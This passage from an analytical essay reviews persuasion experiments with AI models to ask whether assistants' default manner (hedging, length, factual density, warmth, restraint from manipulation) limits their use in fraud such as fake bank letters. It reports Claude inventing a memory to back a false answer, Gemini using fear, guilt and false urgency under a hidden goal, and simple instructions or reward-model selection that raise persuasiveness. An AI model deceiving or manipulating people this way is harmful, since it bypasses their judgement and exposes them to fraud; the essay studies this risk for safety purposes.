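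The result for maximizers is hard to take at face value. Claude wrote about 700 words per quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words comes to about one extra "completely" or "totally" per quiz. One extra word is unlikely to have persuaded many people. More plausibly, maximizers accompany a generally emphatic way of arguing, and the researchers warn that maximizers may be a proxy for something they didn't measure. Their list of maximizers has only eight words and leaves out "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the sample chats.

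Word counts also ignore context, so "completely" counts as a maximizer in "not completely sure", and "about" counts as a hedge in "a book about whales". Errors like these make a real link harder to detect, so hedging may have mattered more than the analysis suggests. Cause and effect are also unclear. The study randomly assigned who talked to Claude, but not how much each persuader hedged, and a persuader might hedge more when the other person is already doubtful.

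A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3, which used more maximizers than Claude but persuaded less. On the types of question common to both studies, compliance was 67.2% for Claude, 62.6% for DeepSeek and 59.3% for people. DeepSeek's overall lead over people could be due to chance, but it did better than they did when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). The comparison with people is weaker because the follow-up had no human persuaders of its own and used the first study's figures. Maximizers were again associated with higher compliance, but they were not enough to make DeepSeek as persuasive as Claude, so something else in DeepSeek's messages probably made them less persuasive.

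Neither study tested a model told to hedge, so they measure uplift but cannot measure a shortfall. An experiment that does so would not be hard to design, since other researchers have already varied hedging in answers and explanations. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) added either hedges or confident phrases to neutral AI answers and measured changes in belief. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) changed only the words that express certainty in a model's explanations and checked that the length stayed about the same. A new study could vary hedging in a persuader's messages in the same way. It should also use current models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 are several generations old.

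### How the models' advantage faded

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and fell by 0.8 points per question, which would leave none by the end. The human persuaders did about as well on the last question as on the first.

The most likely reason is that people noticed when the models were wrong. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers but did not clearly fall when it argued for right ones. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance was 72.6% before this happened and 60.5% afterward. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This fits what Sah and colleagues found about confident advisers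 whose mistakes are discovered, but it doesn't explain why the human persuaders' mistakes had so little effect on compliance.

People may also have grown tired of the models' habits. Claude reused words from its earlier messages only slightly more than people did. But when Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repetitive sentence patterns and rhetorical devices, the counts averaged 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for human persuaders. Longer messages leave more room for such patterns, so length could explain some of the difference.

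The decline in Claude's lead during the quiz offers little protection against a single fake bank letter. The recipient hasn't seen the sender make any mistakes, like a quiz taker on the first question, when Claude's lead was largest. A romance scam can last for weeks, which gives the victim more chances to catch a confident lie, so hedging might even help the fraudster. Sah and colleagues describe earlier experiments with eyewitness testimony in which mistakes badly damaged the credibility of confident witnesses but hurt hesitant ones much less.

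## Long answers and the number of facts in them

In the quiz experiment, the length of Claude's messages may explain more of its lead over human persuaders than its emphatic wording does. A longer message has room for more reasons to believe it. This would count against the idea that wordiness makes an assistant worse at scams, although a busy reader may give up on a page-long letter before reaching the link.

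The invented bank letter could fill its page by thanking the customer three times, or by describing a payment, its date and the department looking into it. Both versions would be long, but only the second would contain much that the customer could check. Researchers call the number of checkable claims a model makes its *information density*. These claims seem to matter a good deal for persuasion. There is less evidence on length by itself, because the largest study counted claims and messages but did not report word counts.

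### A study of 91,000 persuasive conversations

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with adults in the UK. Some of the same researchers later ran the petition experiments. Each participant rated a political proposal, such as allowing police to use live facial recognition in public, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then discussed it with an AI model instructed to win them over, and rated the proposal again. The persuasive effect is the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

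The experiments had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once. They covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations had to last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns over nine minutes.

The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each. On a sample of 198 messages, the counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers, and the accuracy ratings at 0.84. The researchers define density as the total number of claims in a conversation, regardless of length, so a long conversation with ten claims gets the same score as a short one with ten.

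### More text or more facts?

Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.60 points more, an advantage of 52%. The paper reports a 41% advantage for GPT-4o, although 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1.

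A conversation contains more text than one message, but it also lets the model answer the other person's objections, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The advantage was also short-lived. When the researchers followed up a month later, the effect of GPT-4o's conversations had fallen to 3.2 points and the effect of its message to 3.0. Those estimates are imprecise, but the gap probably didn't narrow by chance. The later narrowing would hardly matter to a fraudster who wants a payment the same day.

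The number of messages is a better test because it varied with the models' instructions. Each model got one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was based on *deep canvassing*, in which a campaigner draws out the other person's views before arguing. In the last of the three experiments, models with this instruction sent the most messages, about 7.7 per conversation. Models with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible sent 6.9 and moved opinion by 3.5 points more than the deep canvassing group. Models told to argue like a professional debater sent the fewest, 6.0, and moved opinion by 1.2 points more than those with the basic instruction.

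So conversations with more messages were not more persuasive. The length of each message may still have mattered, since six messages from a debater may contain more words than eight from a listener.

### What an instruction to supply facts adds

The most effective of the eight instructions told the model to lead with evidence, especially information the other person was unlikely to know. It moved opinion by an average of 10.60 points across the experiments, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Telling stories made no difference on average, and appealing to the person's moral values did slightly worse than the basic instruction.

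With the basic instruction, models made between 1.6 and 4.3 checkable claims per conversation, depending on the experiment. With the instruction to supply facts, they made between 8 and 22. The number of messages hardly changed, so each message contained more claims. An assistant can evidently talk about politics for several minutes and state very few facts, even if people describe its default manner as thorough.

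Across all eight instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested, and for 75% among models that had their developers' own post-training. The pattern also held when they replaced the counts with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, so it isn't an artifact of how GPT-4o counts claims.

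The figure of 0.30 points per claim is an average, and the gain varied between experiments. In the last experiment, the instruction to supply facts produced about 17 more claims than the basic instruction and 2.8 points more persuasion, or 0.16 points per claim. In one part of the first experiment, about 6 more claims came with a gain of 2.7 points, or 0.41 per claim. The two experiments used different models, but the gap is what we would expect if the twentieth fact adds less than the fifth.

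The kind of fact matters too. One instruction told models to stress how many other people agreed with the proposal. In the last experiment, models given this instruction made 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as with the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. The researchers also randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to lay out evidence may argue more clearly or sound more expert, which could explain some of the effect.

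The table gives the last experiment's results for four commercial models. The number before each arrow is the average under the seven other instructions, and the number after it is the result under the instruction to supply facts.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
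| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

All four models became more persuasive when they supplied more facts. However, xAI's Grok-3 made the most claims but persuaded less than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. The number of claims is better for predicting how much a given model gains from a change of instruction than for predicting which model persuades best.

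### Whether the facts have to be true

Across all conditions, 81% of the claims were accurate (scored above 50 out of 100). Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When instructed to supply facts, Grok-3 was more persuasive than under the other instructions, even though more than half of its claims were inaccurate.

This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better. The researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to invent evidence whenever that would be more convincing than the truth. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to supply facts, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the other conditions too, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive, once they accounted for the total number of claims. The errors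 seem to be a by-product of making so many factual claims.

That offers little reassurance about fraud, since it suggests that false claims can help to persuade people too. But false political statistics are hard to spot, because few people know the right figure and nobody is likely to look it up in the middle of a chat. A bank's customer knows roughly what they spent last week, so an invented payment could expose a fake letter from the bank. Each extra detail in a scam may therefore carry a risk of exposure that an extra statistic about immigration does not.

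### Is this a shortfall?

If we treat the basic instruction as the default and the instruction to supply facts as the alternative, the formula gives

shortfall = 1 − 8.34/10.60 ≈ 21%

A model told only to persuade would then have about a fifth less effect than it could have had. But the two instructions also led the models to use different evidence, so the 21% reflects a change in strategy as well as manner.

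The basic instruction was to persuade the user and conceal that goal, so it isn't really the default manner either. To measure the effect of wordiness, researchers would have to give a model a fixed list of facts and have it write them up at two lengths, which this study did not do.

The models persuaded less under the basic instruction because they offered too few facts, and there is no sign that they wrote too much. If thoroughness means supplying more information, it would make an assistant more dangerous in this setting. One paragraph of instructions was enough to avoid the loss of persuasiveness, without a jailbreak.

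A determined persuader could recover more than 21%. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the AI model, its instructions, its training and whether it had information about the participant. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, so the average conversation was about 41% less persuasive. The selected conversations again differed in much more than style. They averaged 22.5 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

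### What post-training does to persuasion

The default manner comes largely from post-training, so the most relevant comparisons are between models that differ mainly in their post-training. The study contains a few of these, and they don't suggest that developers' post-training reliably makes a model less persuasive.

The newer of the two GPT-4o versions in the table was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, but the researchers believe the two versions are equally large and differ only in post-training. For comparison, they estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2.

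Even without the instruction to supply facts, the newer version made 6.5 more claims per conversation than the older one. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 2 points of the 3.3-point gap between the versions in those conversations. Something else, perhaps including tone, must account for the rest. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower in the newer version.

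This matters for premise 4, that the manner is stable enough to count on. If a safety team had tested the August version and found it reassuringly unpersuasive, that result would have been out of date by the following March. OpenAI by then had a version of the same model that was over a third more persuasive, before the researchers had trained it for persuasion or altered it. Nothing in the study indicates that OpenAI intended this. A developer could weaken this kind of safeguard by accident while improving something else.

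The supplement to the paper contains a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 72B on ordinary conversations, as they did with the other open models, and it moved opinion by 6.3 points. They also tested Alibaba's own chat version, which has the same size and pre-training, and it moved opinion by 8.7 points, so here the developer's post-training produced the more persuasive model. But the study didn't include any models without post-training, so we can't tell whether post-training itself makes a model less persuasive.

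### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Their most successful method used a *reward model*, which scores another model's outputs. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score.

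This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the August version of GPT-4o. The effect of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B rose from 7.6 to 9.8. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect, perhaps because it mostly taught them to do what they already did.

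Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, from a starting point of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

Choosing among replies comes closer to comparing manners than changing the instruction does, because the model, instruction and issue stay the same and only the reply differs. By this measure, the shortfall was about 34% for the small Llama model and 6% for the commercial ones. The chosen replies could still differ in content, and the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. But at 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for only about 0.35 points of the models' average gain of 2.3. Most of the gain probably came from wording, tone or the choice of argument, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

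The 34% is weak evidence about any company's default manner, because the researchers did the Llama models' chat training themselves. The 6% is more relevant. It could mean that the commercial models' usual replies are already close to the best they can do under a given instruction, or that their manner is so consistent that asking 20 times gets 20 versions of the same reply. In the second case, that consistency would protect people only from an attacker who keeps repeating the same instruction. GPT-4.5, for example, gained 5 points when the instruction changed.

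The results are more worrying for open models, because a group with modest resources could use a reward model to make a small model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024, and no developer's safeguards would prevent it.

### Length without new information

Longer text may also persuade people even when they learn nothing more from it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

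This study tests style more directly than the political experiments do, and its result goes against the idea that wordiness protects people. A reader who can't judge the content may take a long explanation as a sign that the writer knows the subject. However, confidence in an answer may not lead to a click or a payment, and the participants had been asked to read the explanations, unlike someone with forty unread emails.

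### Where nobody expects a long answer

Participants in the political experiments had agreed to take part, were paid and had to pass a short writing test. Most could have stopped after two turns for the same fee but chose to carry on. They expected a discussion, and a paragraph of figures is normal in a discussion of tax policy. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey.

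A scam text has to persuade someone who didn't ask for it and can delete it after one line. If its length puts that person off, they won't read the facts further down. We can't tell from the study how often this happens, because every message in it was about 200 words long. In a casual chat, long, well-informed replies may also hurt the fraudster by revealing that a machine is writing them.

It is also unclear whether facts would help a scam that people do read to the end. In the petition experiments, supplying information was the worst strategy for getting signatures. The letter's details might likewise make the story more believable without getting the customer to act on it today.

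Even if long messages turn out to be worse for scams, length is probably the easiest trait to change. The researchers got 200-word messages by asking for them, and an attacker who finds the default too long can ask for shorter ones.

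## Politeness and warmth

Much of the page-long bank letter is courtesy. One prediction is that this default manner helps the fraudster, because a kind tone builds trust and people do what someone they trust asks. The opposite prediction is that stock courtesy sounds insincere and puts the reader on guard.

The first prediction holds only if warmth raises trust and the extra trust changes what people do. Experiments support the link from warmth to trust, up to a point. The link from trust to action looks weaker. In one experiment, the chatbots that people trusted less raised slightly more money.

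### Courtesy, care and praise

*Politeness* is a set of forms, such as thanks, apologies and requests phrased as suggestions. *Warmth* is apparent care for the other person. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. *Flattery* is praise meant to please. A bank that writes that it "would be grateful" for a reply is polite without being warm. If its letter also compliments the customer on managing money carefully, the compliment is flattery, whether or not the rest of the letter is kind.

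A chatbot can also please people without compliments, by agreeing with them. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun (2025, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*) varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral, and whether it moved towards the user's opinion or kept its own. Moving towards the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, but had the opposite effect for the neutral one. Perhaps the compliments made the agreement look like flattery. If so, a fraudster would do better with a model that flatters less. But Sun measured trust, and people may not act on it.

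None of the experiments described below varied courtesy alone. This gap matters because assistants tend to draft formal, impersonal letters, and courtesy is normal in business email anyway. The results on warmth are more relevant to conversational scams.

### How much trust warmth adds

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied warmth and competence separately. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. Fifty-eight people talked to all nine resulting versions about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each on seven-point scales.

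Trust rose by about 0.5 points when warmth went from minimal to medium, and hardly at all after that. The same step in competence raised trust by about 2 points. Warmth had more effect on how human the chatbot seemed, adding 1.0 points at the medium level and 1.3 at the maximal level, while competence made no clear difference.

Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. People trusted the chatbot about 0.5 points more when it showed that it understood their thoughts and feelings. When it appeared to share those feelings, they felt closer to it, but their trust in it did not clearly change.

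These results suggest that making a fairly friendly assistant even friendlier would add little trust. A fraudster who removed all the warmth might lose some trust, but much less than one whose messages seemed incompetent. Kadambi and colleagues also remark that friendliness without competence frustrated people and made the chatbot seem less human, but their test for a combined effect on human-likeness was not significant.

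The participants had an average age of 21 and knew they were talking to an AI. The chatbot was not trying to get anything from them, and the study measured only their impressions of it.

### Warmth in an argument against experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested the effect of tone in an argument. The 407 people in the final sample, all from the UK, read about a city that planned to build a flood barrier. The city was fictional, so nobody could have a prior opinion about it. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and afterwards they answered both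 questions again.

The assistant drew on the same prewritten arguments for everyone. It was warm to about half the participants, which meant praising their questions in a greeting and adding emojis. It tailored its explanations for about half, using analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The two features varied independently, so there were four versions.

| Assistant | Trust in its honesty (1 to 7) | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
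|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 5.09 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.80 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.87 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 4.79 | 8.2 | 56% |

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth reduced this effect by 7.7 points after adjustment for participants' characteristics (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3), and adding only tailoring reduced it by 7.6. An assistant with both features lowered confidence about as much as one with neither, and the gap of about 3 points between them could be chance.

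Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have revealed an intention to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant look less competent. They also suggest that references to someone's hobbies may have suited a warm assistant but clashed with a neutral one. They did not test any of these explanations.

If we treat the warm version as the default manner, the two untailored assistants give

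shortfall = 1 − 4.0/11.5 ≈ 65%

This is the largest apparent shortfall so far, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. The tailored assistants showed the opposite, with the warm one lowering confidence more than the neutral one, though this difference could be chance. Averaged over tailored and untailored versions, warmth weakened the effect by only 1.9 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 6.5-point loss to a 2.8-point gain. The experiment also had too few people to reliably detect an effect of warmth as small as the one it found. It had an 80% chance of detecting one about a third larger, and significant results from studies this small tend to be overestimates.

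The results are very different when measured by participants' decisions. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 166 rejected it after talking to the assistant. The share was between 54% and 60% for every version, and the differences could easily be chance. For the untailored assistants, the shortfall measured by decisions is about 5%. Only 11 of the 116 people who first rejected the budget later approved it, so the arguments probably did influence people, whatever the tone. However, the study had no comparison group without a persuasive assistant to confirm this.

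A difference of a few points in confidence may be too small to turn a yes into a no. Participants also had nothing at stake, since the city didn't exist. If they had been spending their own money, tone might have mattered more, or it might have mattered less because they would have read the arguments more carefully.

### Whether the warm answers differed in other ways

The warm answers were as long as the neutral ones (about 98 words without tailoring), so length can't explain why the warm ones persuaded less. But the warm answers were easier to read, according to a standard readability formula. Tailored answers were also easier to read than untailored ones, and 21 words longer.

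When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant, but the interaction remained, meaning that each feature's effect depended on whether the other was present. This doesn't prove that readability was the true cause, because the change of tone made the answers easier to read, so adjusting for readability may remove part of the effect of tone. Neither length nor readability clearly predicted how far a person's confidence fell.

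The neutral version may be closer to an assistant's default manner than the warm version. Greetings, praise and emojis are closer to flattery than to care, and few assistants would put an emoji in a bank letter. Participants rated even the neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint. If the neutral version is closer to the default, the default manner was the more persuasive one here, and adding praise and emojis made it less persuasive.

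### When people want a fact

An earlier experiment by the same team found that a similar kind of warmth made people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with four options each. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 offered an answer to every question and was wrong on half. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with praise for the question, used emotional words and emojis, and closed with a friendly offer of more help.

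When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjustment for factors such as general trust in chatbots. Warmth did not clearly lower accuracy on those questions, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. Across all six questions, the effect of warmth on agreement could be due to chance. Participants could search the web, and warmth did not clearly affect whether they did.

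In the flood experiment, people weighed an argument against expert opinion, while in the quiz they wanted a fact they didn't know. A customer reading about a problem with their account is arguably in the same position as the people taking the quiz, so the quiz may be the better guide to how customers would respond to the bank letter.

The neutral version in the quiz was close to a true default, because the researchers had already found GPT-4.1 fairly neutral on factual questions and gave it no instruction about tone. The default manner therefore won less agreement with false answers than a warmer one did. This is a shortfall for someone misusing the model, but a short instruction to be warmer removed it.

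### Trusting a speaker and doing what they ask

The table for the flood experiment has separate columns for trust, opinion and decision because they are different outcomes. Trust hardly differed between the four assistants, but the fall in participants' confidence in the experts differed a good deal. Trust also had two parts. Participants who thought the assistant honest and unbiased tended to lose more confidence, while those who felt comfortable relying on it tended to lose less. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so the ratings may be a result of the decision.

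*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and willingness to donate. In the study, 360 people from the EU and the UK chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which acted as a fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. It was given one of eight personalities that were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational in their wording. Each participant then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give.

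Donations did not differ clearly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). Pessimistic fundraisers received slightly more than optimistic ones, even though people trusted them less and thought them less competent. The difference in donations was at the edge of statistical significance and explained about 1% of the variation. Genç and colleagues suggest that the gloomy conversations lowered people's mood and that some gave money to feel better, but they did not test this.

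Across all participants, each extra point of trust went with about €0.97 more in donations, but the tone that lowered trust did not lower donations. The correlation may exist because people who care about wildlife both trust a wildlife fundraiser more and give more, whatever the fundraiser's tone. Surveys that find a link between trust and compliance have the same problem, so we can't use them to estimate how much a fraudster would gain by sounding kinder.

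The experiment did not vary warmth or politeness directly. The submissive style came closest, since those fundraisers spoke hesitantly and apologetically and asked many questions. People thought them slightly more benevolent than the authoritative fundraisers but donated about the same amount. They may not have noticed the submissiveness, since in a separate check with 193 people, only about a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive fundraiser recognised it as submissive. With some 45 people per personality, the study could also have been too small to detect a small effect on donations.

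In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot that argued for different moral judgements shifted the judgements of the 53 participants, but they did not rate it as clearly more likeable or more convincing than a control chatbot. Asking people whether they found a message persuasive may therefore miss much of its effect.

Familiarity does not guarantee influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for four weeks to build familiarity and trust. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, after which a single open argument shifted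 their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

Everyone in that experiment had time to get used to the chatbot, so the experiment can't measure what familiarity adds. It does show that a familiar chatbot may achieve little if it can only hint. A fraudster eventually has to ask for the money, and the open argument may be the better comparison for that request.

### Training a model to be warm

Most of these experiments used instructions to change a chatbot's tone. Developers can also train a model to be warm, which can change its answers as well as its tone. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to make 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

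The models trained to be warm gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Training three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so the extra errors probably came from the warmth rather than the training itself. Instructing models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

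Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so developers can change a model's warmth without much changing how often it refuses. They did not test whether warmth survives when refusals fail. The warm models' answers were also shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, so a friendlier assistant is not necessarily wordier.

The study measured the models' accuracy and agreement with users, not whether people trusted or obeyed them. It is most clearly relevant to fraud where the victim talks to the model directly, as in a romance scam. A model that tends to agree might confirm a lonely person's belief that they have found a partner, which helps the fraudster. The same tendency could hurt the fraudster if the victim says the whole thing looks like a scam, because the model may agree when a successful swindler would argue.

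## Reluctance to deceive or manipulate

An assistant that agrees too readily with a suspicious victim hampers the fraudster by accident. Training could also make a model unwilling to lie to people or pressure them. It might write the bank letter but leave out the threat to close the account. This restraint is separate from style, since even a courteous letter can include a made-up deadline and fee.

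Even a restrained model could do most of what the fraudster needs. The letter depends on one lie, that the bank sent it, and a model can repeat that lie without adding threats or false deadlines. Restraint also seems to weaken when a model's task is to persuade. In the quiz experiment, Claude supported a false answer with an invented memory, and in the political experiments, accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose.

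### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. *Rational persuasion* has an open goal and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if these stand up to the other person's scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Deception*, deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it restricts a person's choices by force.

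A real bank uses rational persuasion when it describes a suspicious payment and explains how to check it. If the bank invented a deadline to rush its customers, it would be manipulating them. Fraudsters can't use rational persuasion because they have to hide their goal, even if everything else in their letter is true.

By this definition, the process of manipulation harms people whether or not it works, because it bypasses their judgement, and the outcome may also be harmful. The researchers therefore measured both *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy*, how far its messages change what people believe or do. A fraud victim's losses depend on efficacy, so a model's restraint protects the victim only if using fewer manipulative tactics makes its messages less effective.

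### Gemini with and without manipulative tactics

The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the US, the UK and India. In the policy experiments, participants considered a national issue such as live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

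Everyone gave an initial opinion, saw a one-sided case and gave a final opinion. They then had two chances to act on that opinion, one of which involved giving up or risking bonus money. For instance, people in the policy experiments could sign a petition and donate to a campaign group. They learned only afterwards that the group didn't exist.

About a third of the participants read the one-sided case on cards. The others discussed the subject with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, for at least five turns. For half of them, Gemini had instructions to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics. For the other half, its instructions did not mention these tactics and prohibited it from inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone.

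This section calls these the manipulative and restrained versions. The restraint came at least partly from the instructions, so the study can't show how honest Gemini would have been without them.

Another AI model searched Gemini's replies on public policy for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging or scapegoating some other group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant
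- casting doubt on the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one of them in 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8% of the restrained version's. These rates are approximate because the checking model, though right about 95% of the time on clear cases, agreed with human annotators on only 57% of a set chosen to include borderline ones. Still, counting errors probably don't explain a gap this wide.

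In conversations between Gemini and simulated participants, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. When Gemini's task was to help the simulated participant reach a decision, the rate was 1.9%. A hidden goal seems to make a model more manipulative even when nobody asks it to manipulate.

### Whether the tactics changed more minds

The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. A belief counts as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80 out of 100. Only people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side could strengthen a belief, and only those who leaned the other way could change sides.

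| Outcome | Manipulative version | Restrained version | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
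| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On public policy, the manipulative version used the tactics more than three times as often as the restrained version but did not do clearly better on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the two versions differed clearly on only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance and both measures of belief in health. All six differences in behaviour could be due to chance.

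The researchers conclude that how readily a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how much it influences people. A safety team that finds its model rarely threatens or misleads people therefore can't infer that the model has little influence over them. The restrained version could still offer facts and arguments, which seemed to matter a great deal in the political experiments.

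However, the tactics may still give a small advantage. The manipulative version did at least slightly better on all twelve outcomes. On public policy, it got about 3.5 percentage points more people to change sides, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points fewer to 10 points more.

Finance provides the clearest estimate of a shortfall. After subtracting the result for the cards, the effects on strengthened beliefs give

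shortfall = 1 − 24.9/32.2 ≈ 23%

This figure is probably too high, because the cards were persuasive too, and subtracting their effect makes the proportional gap between the versions look larger. It also doesn't apply to what people did with their money, since nearly as many staked their bonus after talking to the restrained version.

On health, the restrained version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants also rated it less knowledgeable than the manipulative version (2.8 versus 3.3 out of 5). The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in health safeguards may have made it stick closely to its instructions and become less engaging. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the model's trained caution weakened its influence here. That caution would be specific to medicine, though, so a letter about a bank account wouldn't trigger it.

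In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting, which would make such appeals look less effective than they are.

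Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing clearly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act. A test of attitudes in one country may therefore be a poor guide to actions in another.

The study does not closely resemble fraud. Gemini spoke to the participants directly, and the researchers did not examine models that write manipulative material for someone else to send. The stakes were also low because the researchers could not ethically cause real harm. A false deadline might matter far more to someone who believes their savings are at risk.

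### Willingness to argue for harmful aims

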